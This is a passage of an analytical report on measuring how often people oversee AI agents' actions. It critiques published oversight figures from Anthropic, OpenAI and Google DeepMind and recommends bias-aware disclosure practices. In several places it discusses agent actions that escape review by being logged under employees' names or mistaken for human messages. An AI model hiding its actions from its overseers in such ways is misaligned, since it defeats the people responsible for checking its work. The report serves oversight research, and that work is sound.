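Merge times don't resolve the ambiguity. In July and August, the median time to merge was 13 minutes for ZCode, 20 for Claude Code and 47 for Cursor. Even a short merge time is compatible with careful reading, because it is measured from when someone opens the request, and a developer working in a terminal may have finished reading the code by then. A request can also stay open for a long time without anybody looking at the code.

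A team that controls its log can avoid the problem by recording self-review as a separate category. The entry would show that the developer who ran the agent read the change, without implying that a second person did. The team could then publish separate rates for self-review and review by a second person.

### Anthropic's 73%

Anthropic estimates that 73% of tool calls had a human in the loop, based on a random sample of 998,481 calls made through its public API, the service that connects customers' software to Claude. Claude made every call in the sample, so the sample has no hidden agent actions of the kind that affect GitHub data. Whether a person was involved is uncertain, because Claude inferred this from each call's instructions and conversation history.

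Anthropic checked some of these judgements by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. This is partly because a conversation can contain a person's words without that person directing the agent, for example when software asks Claude to moderate a user's message. An orchestrator's automatic prompts could cause the same mistake.

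This is a form of approver misattribution, so the earlier correction applies. If a share *w* of the apparent involvement is false, the rate falls to 73% × (1 − *w*), which is 65.7% when *w* is 10% and 58.4% when it is 20%.

Anthropic calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound, but they cover only what was visible to Claude. Customers may review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic can't observe. Suppose 10% of the apparent involvement is false, and people later review a fifth of the calls that had no real involvement at the time. The share with some human oversight would then be 72.6%, almost exactly the published figure. The post is also unclear about which number is the bound. In one footnote, it is the estimates of human involvement. In another, Anthropic expects 80% to be an upper bound on calls with direct human oversight. In the main text, 80% is the share of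 calls from agents with at least one safeguard, which could be a restriction on what the agent may do.

Averages also hide differences between tasks. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks as having human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. The true gap could be larger if complex tasks involve more automatic prompts and Claude misclassifies some of them as human. Because Anthropic sampled individual calls, agents that make many calls, such as those that edit files repeatedly, count more toward the 73% average.

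The post gives no numerical error rate, although it refers readers to an appendix for details of the validation. A rate from that validation might not apply to the 73%, which is a risk with any error rate borrowed from other data. Anthropic couldn't inspect customers' data by hand for privacy reasons, and it validated Claude's judgements against internal data where possible. Its staff may use agents quite differently from customers whose software runs unattended.

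### OpenAI's intervention figures

OpenAI measures how often its researchers intervene while an agent works. In September 2026, it reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded.

The figure excludes tasks that failed or whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. People may have intervened more often in those tasks because the agent was in trouble, or less often because nobody was watching. "Over half" therefore can't be assumed to apply to all the work researchers gave to agents.

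OpenAI adds that its measures of agent use cover "most, but not all" usage, because researchers' tools change quickly. "Most" means only that less than half is missing. The missing use can be treated like hidden actions. Suppose people intervened in 60% of the recorded successful tasks. If the data omit 10% of all successful tasks, the true share is between 54% and 64%. If they omit 30%, it is between 42% and 72%, and "over half" is no longer certain.

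The classifier could also count an agent's instruction as a human intervention. OpenAI's researchers use subagents, which other agents start and direct, and the data may have recorded a parent agent's instructions as user messages. OpenAI doesn't report how often this happens, or whether its method prevents it.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the company's November update, which reports how often agents succeeded without intervention. Agents succeeded alone in 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The other 54% of the shorter tasks in October include ones the agent failed, so people were not necessarily involved in all of them. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

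Misattribution could distort these shares in either direction. Agents look more independent than they were if interventions are missing from the data, and less independent if automatic prompts are counted as human. If 10% of the October tasks recorded as successes without intervention had needed help, the 46% would fall to 41.4%.

The update also puts a rough limit on how much unrecorded watching there could have been. By October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. A researcher who spent eight hours doing nothing but watching one agent at a time could watch only about ten and a half minutes of each hour of agent activity. Review isn't limited in the same way, because people can check a finished result much faster than an agent produces it.

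The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The 26% therefore doesn't measure unsupervised work and can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%. The index behind the 26% also relies partly on Claude's own ratings and weights tasks by how long they would take a person.

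### Google DeepMind's 88%

Google DeepMind's figure covers code changes and counts human involvement broadly. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that about 88% of changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's own *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists as a finding that "Some components of AI R&D are getting automated, but humans remain involved".

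Steering and contributing are much weaker conditions than review. A person can steer an agent by writing one sentence of instructions, or contribute to a large change by writing a few lines of it, without reading what the agent produced. The 88% is closest to the share of all work in which a human took part. Agent actions logged as human can only make that figure too high.

Suppose that 10% of the human involvement behind the 88% was really an agent's. This could happen if agents committed code under employees' names, or if an orchestrator's prompts were counted as human steering. Correcting the error would lower the published figure by a tenth, to 79.2% (88% × 0.9), but it would raise the share of changes made without a person by almost three quarters, from 12% to 20.8%.

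| Share of the human involvement that was really an agent's | Changes with a human involved | Changes without |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| 2% | 86.2% | 13.8% |
| 5% | 83.6% | 16.4% |
| 10% | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| 13.6% | 76.0% | 24.0% |

The autonomous share doubles at an error of 13.6%. This share matters more than the 88% to someone worried about unsupervised AI research, and it is much more sensitive to misattribution. The true level of human involvement could also be above 88% if people gave some instructions outside the recorded systems, for instance in a conversation that led to the change.

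### What the companies would need to publish

Neither Anthropic's post nor OpenAI's September report gives a misattribution rate, which is how often its data record software's actions as a person's. A rate for the 88% would belong beside Google's discussion of how far AI has automated its research. Without such rates, readers can calculate what would have to hold for each claim to be true, but they can't tell whether it is true.

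| Published figure | Example of a claim | Largest error the claim can withstand | What the company would have to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 73% of tool calls | A person was involved in at least 60% | 17.8% of the apparent involvement is false | How often Claude finds a person where there was none, in customers' calls |
| OpenAI, over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | People intervened in at least half | 16.7% of tasks are missing, if the recorded share is 60% | How many tasks the data miss, and how many interventions came from software |
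| Google DeepMind, 88% of code changes | A person was involved in at least 80% | 9.1% of the involvement was an agent's | How often the count treats an agent's steps as a person's |

Each limit assumes that the other kinds of error are absent. If OpenAI's data missed 10% of tasks, and 10% of the tasks with a recorded intervention had only automatic interventions, the lowest possible share would be 60% × 0.9 × 0.9 = 48.6%. With only one of these errors, it would be 54%.

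A company could measure its error rate by checking a small sample of its own records. Google DeepMind, for example, could take 400 random code changes from the 88% and establish who had steered or contributed to each. If the supposed human was actually an agent in 40 of them, the corrected figure would be 79.2%, with a 95% interval of about 76% to 81%. The company would also have to check some of the other 12% for human steering that its records had missed.

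## How a bias of known direction should enter a safety report

An organisation that has met the conditions set out earlier can say that its recorded oversight rate is too high, but it still has to decide which number to put first in its safety report. The table applies four reporting practices to the running example, after the organisation has checked 400 of the entries logged as human.

| Practice | What the organisation would publish |
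|---|---|
| Recorded rate with a caveat | 90%, with a warning that the log may record some agent actions as human |
| Corrected estimate | 74.3%, with a 95% interval of 69% to 80% |
| Less favourable bound | At least 69% |
| Intervals under successively stronger assumptions | 34.6% to 97.1% from the log alone; 58.7% to 93.5% with the sample's upper limit on hidden actions; 69% to 80% with its findings on reviews as well |

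Without the check, the organisation would have no corrected estimate, and its less favourable bound would be 34.6%.

### The recorded rate with a caveat

The first practice takes the least work, but its caveat leaves out the size of the bias and would be just as accurate if the true rate were 89% or 35%. The practice also discourages checking, because an organisation can keep its 90% unless it investigates its log and finds that the figure should have been almost 16 points lower.

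A caveat is more useful if it gives the direction of the error and the reasons for it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this in February 2026 when it estimated how much time Claude Code had saved seven of its technical staff. It used a language model to estimate, from 5,305 transcripts, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. It then divided these estimates by the time the staff had spent, which gave speedups of about 1.5 to 13 times. METR calls these figures a "soft upper bound" on the true gain.

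METR gives several reasons to think its measured speedup is too high. Staff used the agent for some jobs that they would otherwise have skipped, and mostly chose tasks where they expected it to help. The language model's time estimate was longer than the human's in most of the 34 cases that had both. When METR asked several staff members how much faster they had worked, all their answers were below the measured speedup.

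The bound is "soft" because some errors, such as misattributed messages, could bias the estimate in the opposite direction. METR counted a person as working during any ten-minute period in which they had typed a message. One agent's message to another can look like one a person typed, which would overstate the working time and so understate the gain. METR read 100 random messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of the messages attributed to that user could still be an agent's, or more if the agent's messages are too convincing to recognise.

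An organisation that has evidence about the direction of the bias but no random sample could follow METR's example. It would call its 90% oversight rate a soft upper bound, explain why people probably review AI actions logged as human less often, and list the errors that might have the opposite effect. Readers would still not know whether the true rate was 85% or 50%.

### The corrected estimate

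In metrology, the science of measurement, the rule is to correct results for known, significant biases. The international guide to measurement uncertainty (the GUM) assumes that a result "has been corrected for all recognised significant systematic effects". A leaflet from Eurachem, a network of analytical laboratories, quotes this rule and lists what to ask before making a correction, namely whether the laboratory understands the cause of the bias, whether it can reliably determine the size, and whether the bias is the same for all the samples it tests.

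In the running example, the 400-entry check answers the second question by estimating the bias at 15.7 points, give or take 5.4. Error rates borrowed from public projects can't supply this estimate. Investigators who trace the hidden actions to agents using employees' logins would also know the cause of the bias. The third question matters if the organisation publishes a rate for each team, because an average correction of 15.7 points could be badly wrong for some teams.

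Sometimes an organisation knows the size of the bias but can't easily correct every figure. It might check its log once a year, for instance, while an internal dashboard shows the recorded rate every week. Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry (1997), in *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias*, dealt with the same problem in factories, where correcting each measurement by hand can be slow and cause mistakes. They strongly recommend correcting wherever possible. Otherwise, they would state the bias with its sign and make the interval lopsided. If *y* is the uncorrected result, *δ* (delta) its bias and *U* the margin that a corrected result would have, the interval runs from

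*y* − (*U* + *δ*) to *y* + (*U* − *δ*),

and either margin becomes zero if the formula makes it negative. With *y* at 90%, *δ* at 15.7 points and *U* at 5.4, the lower margin is 21.1 points and the upper one is zero. The dashboard would therefore show 90%, with a range of 68.9% to 90%. This is about twice as wide as the interval around the corrected rate, but it contains that interval and shows which way the error goes.

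Phillips and colleagues wrote their paper partly because some manufacturers were treating a known bias as just another random error. Doing so in the running example would give 90% plus or minus 31 points, a range that extends above 120%.

The main weakness of a corrected estimate is that readers can mistake its interval for a complete account of the uncertainty. The range of 69% to 80% covers only sampling error, so the organisation has to separately list other possible errors, such as false approvals.

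### The case for leading with the less favourable bound

A company reporting on its own agents is like a drugmaker reporting on its own trial, since each benefits from a good result and controls the data. Drug regulators put the burden of missing data on the drugmaker. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on Missing Data in Confirmatory Clinical Trials* (2010) requires approval to rest on an analysis that can exclude important bias in favour of the new drug. A trial that classes patients as responders or non-responders would normally count anyone who withdrew early as a non-responder. The guideline also describes a worst-case test, which gives missing patients the worst outcome if they took the new drug and the best outcome if they were in the control group. If the drug still looks better, missing data can't explain its advantage.

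Auditors also worry more about false reassurance than about false alarms. FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), a standard from the UK's audit regulator since superseded by FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), makes false reassurance their primary concern. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American equivalent, explains why. An auditor whose sample wrongly suggests a serious error in the accounts does more work and would ordinarily discover the mistake, but an auditor whose sample wrongly suggests that the accounts are fine may stop there.

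Oversight rates have the same asymmetry. Managers have a reason to investigate a rate that looks too low, and they may find reviews that the log missed, but nobody has a reason to look for agent actions logged as human when the rate is a reassuring 90%.

Leading with the bound also gives an organisation a reason to improve its records. With the log alone, the organisation in the running example could claim only that its oversight rate was at least 34.6%. Checking 400 entries would let it claim at least 69%. If it led with the recorded rate instead, publishing the result of the same check would lower its headline figure from 90% to 74.3%. It makes sense to give the organisation this incentive because it decides which accounts its agents use and how much its log records.

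### The case against, and some replies

A very wide range may tell readers almost nothing. The lower bound of 34.6% would be the same whether the log was perfect or agents had taken all 32,000 unreviewed actions logged as human. The range is wide because the organisation has no evidence to distinguish these cases, and a few hundred checks would narrow it considerably. The problem is more serious where checking is impossible, for example because the organisation has deleted the relevant records.

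Cautious assumptions can also compound. The best estimate in the running example is 74.3%. Assuming that people reviewed none of the 8,000 hidden actions lowers it to 64.3%, and using the upper limit for the number of hidden actions then lowers it to 58.7%. Assuming that 5% of the approvals on visible actions were false reduces it further to 55.8%, and assuming that investigators missed a fifth of the hidden actions brings it to 51.3%. Each assumption is defensible, but they are unlikely to all be right, and a reader who sees only 51.3% can't tell how cautious it is.

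The same problem arises when someone combines figures from several organisations. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting of some measures of AI research, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. Suppose ten companies of equal size each had the running example's results and reported only the lower end of the interval. The average of their figures would be 68.9%. If they reported their estimates and margins instead, the government could calculate a lower limit of about 72.6% for the average, because sampling errors partly cancel out.

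Analysts should estimate each quantity as accurately as possible and apply caution once, to the final figure. The interval of 69% to 80% follows this approach for sampling error, because the number of hidden actions and their reviews come from the same sample.

Readers can also mistake a bound for a measurement. Trials of stop-smoking programmes often follow the Russell Standard, which counts anyone who can't be reached as still smoking. The reasoning, according to *An exploration of the missing data mechanism*, is that successful quitters are usually keen to report their success. But the paper also objects that some of the supporting evidence came from only fifty people in a hospital trial, and that treating every filled-in answer as known can make the results look too precise. An organisation that counts all hidden actions as unreviewed should therefore write "at least 64.3%", not "64.3%".

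The hardest objection to answer is that a company that reports honestly can look worse than one that never checked its log. Suppose two companies have identical logs. One publishes the recorded oversight rate of 90% without checking it, and the other checks its log and publishes "at least 69%". A newspaper that ranked them by these figures would place the first company higher.

If everyone followed the same rule, the company that hadn't checked would have to report "at least 34.6%" and would come second. Outsiders could calculate that figure if the company published the four counts in its log (reviewed and unreviewed actions, under agents' and people's names). But a company is under no pressure to follow a voluntary rule that makes it look worse, so this reply depends on a regulator, an industry body or a widely read index adopting the rule. Until then, a careful company can protect itself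 a little by printing its recorded rate next to the bound, so that readers can compare it with other companies' recorded rates.

Finally, false alarms could make oversight worse too. A company that believed its rate was 51% might require many more approvals, and Mitchell and colleagues warned that people who approve one request after another stop paying attention.

### Setting a tolerable error in advance

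Auditors can be cautious about a decision without distorting the estimate behind it. They first decide how much error would be acceptable, then project the errors in a sample to the whole account and compare the two. In one of PCAOB's examples, an auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items and finds a total overstatement of $3,000, which projects to $60,000 for all 1,000. In another, the tolerable error is $50,000 in a $1 million account. A projected error of $10,000 would be reassuring, but one just under $50,000 might not be, because the true error could easily exceed the limit.

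An organisation could treat its oversight rate in the same way. Suppose it has promised that people will review at least 70% of agents' actions. If it records a rate of 90%, that figure can be up to 20 points too high and the organisation will still have kept its promise. The 400-entry check puts the error at 15.7 points, but the interval extends to 21.1, so the organisation can't yet say it has kept its promise. It should check more entries. If 1,600 checks gave the same percentages, the interval would extend only to about 18.4 points, which is within the limit.

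The audit standards also cover items that nobody can verify, perhaps because the documents are lost. Under the 2009 FRC standard, the auditor counts such an item as an error. Under PCAOB's rule, the auditor can leave the item unexamined if counting it as an error wouldn't change the conclusion, but otherwise has to consider other ways to get the evidence. In the running example, the oversight rate would fall to 65% if all 20 unresolved entries in the sample were unreviewed agent actions. That is below the promised 70%, so the organisation would need other evidence about those entries.

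### Intervals under successively stronger assumptions

The fourth practice is the step-by-step procedure that Molinari described for bounds. It lets each reader use the range that fits the evidence they accept.

Jackson, White and colleagues (2014), in *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data*, show why it helps to include moderate assumptions as well as extreme ones. They reanalysed a trial of group sessions for people trying to stop smoking, in which 24% of the final outcomes were missing. They used the odds ratio, which compares the odds of smoking in the two groups and is below 1 if the sessions helped. It ranged from 0.40 to 1.05 under various extreme assumptions about the missing outcomes, and from 0.59 to 0.79 under more moderate ones. A reader who saw only the first range might conclude that the trial had shown very little.

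An organisation that reports several intervals could also put the most flattering one in its press release and leave the others in an appendix. EMA reduces this risk in drug trials by requiring companies to specify their main analysis and their alternatives before they see the results. It adds that several methods with similar assumptions aren't an adequate test, because they would all be wrong if those assumptions were false. An organisation could likewise announce before each reporting period how it will identify agent actions, how many entries it will check and which figure it will present first.

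An organisation that has checked a random sample should lead with the corrected estimate and its interval, and use the interval's lower end to judge whether it has met a minimum. One that hasn't should lead with the lower bound, because it has no sound basis for a point estimate. Both should give the full set of intervals directly below.

### Which figure is cautious depends on the claim

No single set of assumptions is cautious for every claim. The table shows what four extreme assumptions about the 80,000 entries logged as human would imply.

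| Entries logged as human that were really the agent's | Agent's share of all actions | Oversight rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 20% | 90% |
| All the unreviewed ones | 52% | 34.6% |
| All the reviewed ones | 68% | 97.1% |
| All | 100% | 66% |

The second row is the most cautious basis for claiming that agents are well supervised, while the last row, where the oversight rate is almost twice as high, is the most cautious for claiming that agents do little of the work. An organisation trying not to understate its agents' activity might count every doubtful entry as the agent's. If people had reviewed more than 90% of those entries, doing so would raise its oversight rate above the recorded 90%. An organisation making both claims therefore needs a separate bound for each.

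A rule that is cautious for a single group may not be cautious when two groups are compared. In the smoking trial that Jackson and colleagues reanalysed, outcomes were missing for 28% of the control group but only 18% of the people offered group sessions. Assuming that the missing people smoked about as often as similar people in the same group gave an odds ratio of 0.72. Counting them all as smokers added more smokers to the control group and lowered the ratio to 0.62, which made the sessions look more effective. Neither result was statistically significant. A more cautious test would count only the missing people in the group offered sessions as smokers, which gives 0.93.

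If an organisation compares two teams by their lower bounds, the team with the more accurate log may appear better supervised even if the true oversight rates are equal. The organisation can conclude that one team has more oversight only if that team's lower bound is above the other team's upper bound.

Missing cases may also need different treatment for different outcomes. *Pharmacological and electronic cigarette interventions for smoking cessation in adults*, a systematic review, counts people who dropped out as smokers, which keeps the estimated quit rates low. But it doesn't assume that they had no serious side effects, because side effects may be why they left. Similarly, an organisation shouldn't assume that hidden agent actions caused no incidents just because no incidents are linked to them in its log.

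Some HIV trials enrol patients whose treatment is already working and switch some of them to a new drug. Earlier trials counted the patients whose virus stayed suppressed. According to guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, most of those who didn't count as successes had failed for reasons other than losing control of the virus, such as stopping the drug because of side effects or losing contact with the researchers. Patients usually knew which treatment they were getting and may have wanted the new one, so failures for these other reasons seemed to bias the comparison. The FDA therefore now recommends measuring how many patients lose control of the virus. An organisation could similarly report the agent actions that it has confirmed nobody reviewed, separately from those whose review status it doesn't know.

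### When better attribution changes the trend

Oversight rates from different years are hard to compare if the log has become better at identifying agents. In the example below, the AI provider's usage records show that agents take 28,000 actions every year. People review 20,800 of them each year, so the true rate never changes. In the second year, the log identifies half of the agent actions it used to miss, and in the third it identifies all of them.

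| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actions logged as the agent's | 20,000 | 24,000 | 28,000 |
| Of these, reviewed | 18,000 | 19,400 | 20,800 |
| Recorded rate | 90% | 80.8% | 74.3% |
| Lowest possible rate | 64.3% | 69.3% | 74.3% |
| True rate | 74.3% | 74.3% | 74.3% |

The recorded rate falls by almost 16 points and the lower bound rises by 10, although people supervise the agents just as before. A company would seem to be getting worse if it led with the recorded rate and better if it led with the bound. If staff moved to a coding tool that left fewer traces, both trends would reverse. Even if oversight had improved and people had reviewed 78% of agents' actions in the third year, the recorded rate would still have fallen by 12 points.

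Smoking trials have a similar problem. *Interpreting the Outcomes of Automated Internet-Based Randomized Trials* gives the example of a programme with a true quit rate of 20%. If researchers count everyone they can't reach as a smoker, they will report a quit rate of 20% when they reach everybody, 14% when they reach 70% and 8% when they reach 40%.

An organisation that changes how it identifies agents should mark a break in the series and apply the old and new methods to the same period. In the second year of the example, the old method would still give 90% and the new one 80.8%. Publishing both figures would show that better attribution caused the whole 9.2-point fall. If the organisation has kept its raw logs, it can recalculate earlier years with the new method. Otherwise, it should start a new line on the chart and avoid calculating any change across the break.

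Organisations can't always tell when a break has happened, because software updates and changes in which agents staff use can also affect the log's labels. A report should therefore list the tools and settings in use.

Repeating the random check each year avoids most of these problems, because it estimates the true rate directly. But it detects only large changes. If each year's estimate has a margin of error of 5.4 points, the difference between two years has a margin of about 7.6 points, so the organisation couldn't tell whether a fall from 74% to 70% was real or due to chance.

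### What current rules ask for

Reporting rules give companies little guidance on which figure to publish. In January, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) observed in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, that the first transparency laws for advanced AI do not focus on signs of how far AI research has been automated. Outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

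The main duties in the best-known AI rules don't amount to a general requirement to publish an error rate for a company's oversight rate. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and its code of practice calls for makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and report severe risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A company can meet these duties without calculating how often people review its agents' actions. Regulators might still ask for an error rate if a company used its oversight rate as evidence that a risk was low.

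Proposals for new rules also leave a gap. For confidential reporting to governments, Chan and colleagues suggest starting with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert their developers, and the division of computing power and spending. They instead recommend that companies study AI outputs retrospectively, which is the closest item to a review rate.

A rule could require any company that publishes an oversight rate to also publish the four counts in its log, its method for identifying agents, and the results of a random check or a statement that it hasn't done one. Outsiders could then check the rate by calculating the worst-case bounds themselves. Companies wouldn't have to reveal individual actions, although some might object that the totals show how heavily they rely on agents.

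### A sample disclosure

The disclosure below covers the running example. It assumes that the organisation doesn't count an employee reading their own agent's work as a review and hasn't yet checked the entries logged as the agent's.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Headline | People reviewed about 74% of agents' actions (95% interval: 69% to 80%). The log shows 90%, which is too high because it records some agent actions under employees' names. |
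| Definition | The rate is the share of all agent actions that a person reviewed or approved. An action is one commit, tool call, file change or approval. The person who ran the agent doesn't count as its reviewer. |
| Recorded rate | 90%, or 18,000 of the 20,000 actions logged as the agent's. Another 80,000 actions are logged as human, of which people reviewed 48,000. |
| Validation design | Investigators examined 400 random entries from the 80,000, using the AI provider's billing records, employees' computer records and interviews. They found 40 agent actions, of which people had reviewed 14. No entries remained unresolved. |
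| Corrected rate | 74.3%, with a 95% interval of 69% to 80% for sampling error only. |
| Bounds | 34.6% to 97.1% from the log alone. 58.7% to 93.5% with the sample's upper limit on hidden actions, but no assumption about how often people reviewed them. |
| Assumptions | All 20,000 entries logged as the agent's are correct. People gave every approval credited to them, and the log contains all their reviews. The investigators recognised every agent action in the sample. The first two bounds don't depend on the investigators' findings about reviews. |
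| Direction of remaining bias | Unknown. False approvals would make 74.3% too high: if 5% of all reviews were automatic, the rate would be 70.6%. Unrecorded reviews would make it too low. Agent actions that the investigators missed, or human actions logged as the agent's, could push it either way. |
| Comparison with earlier years | None. This is the first year with a random check, and earlier reports gave only the recorded rate. |
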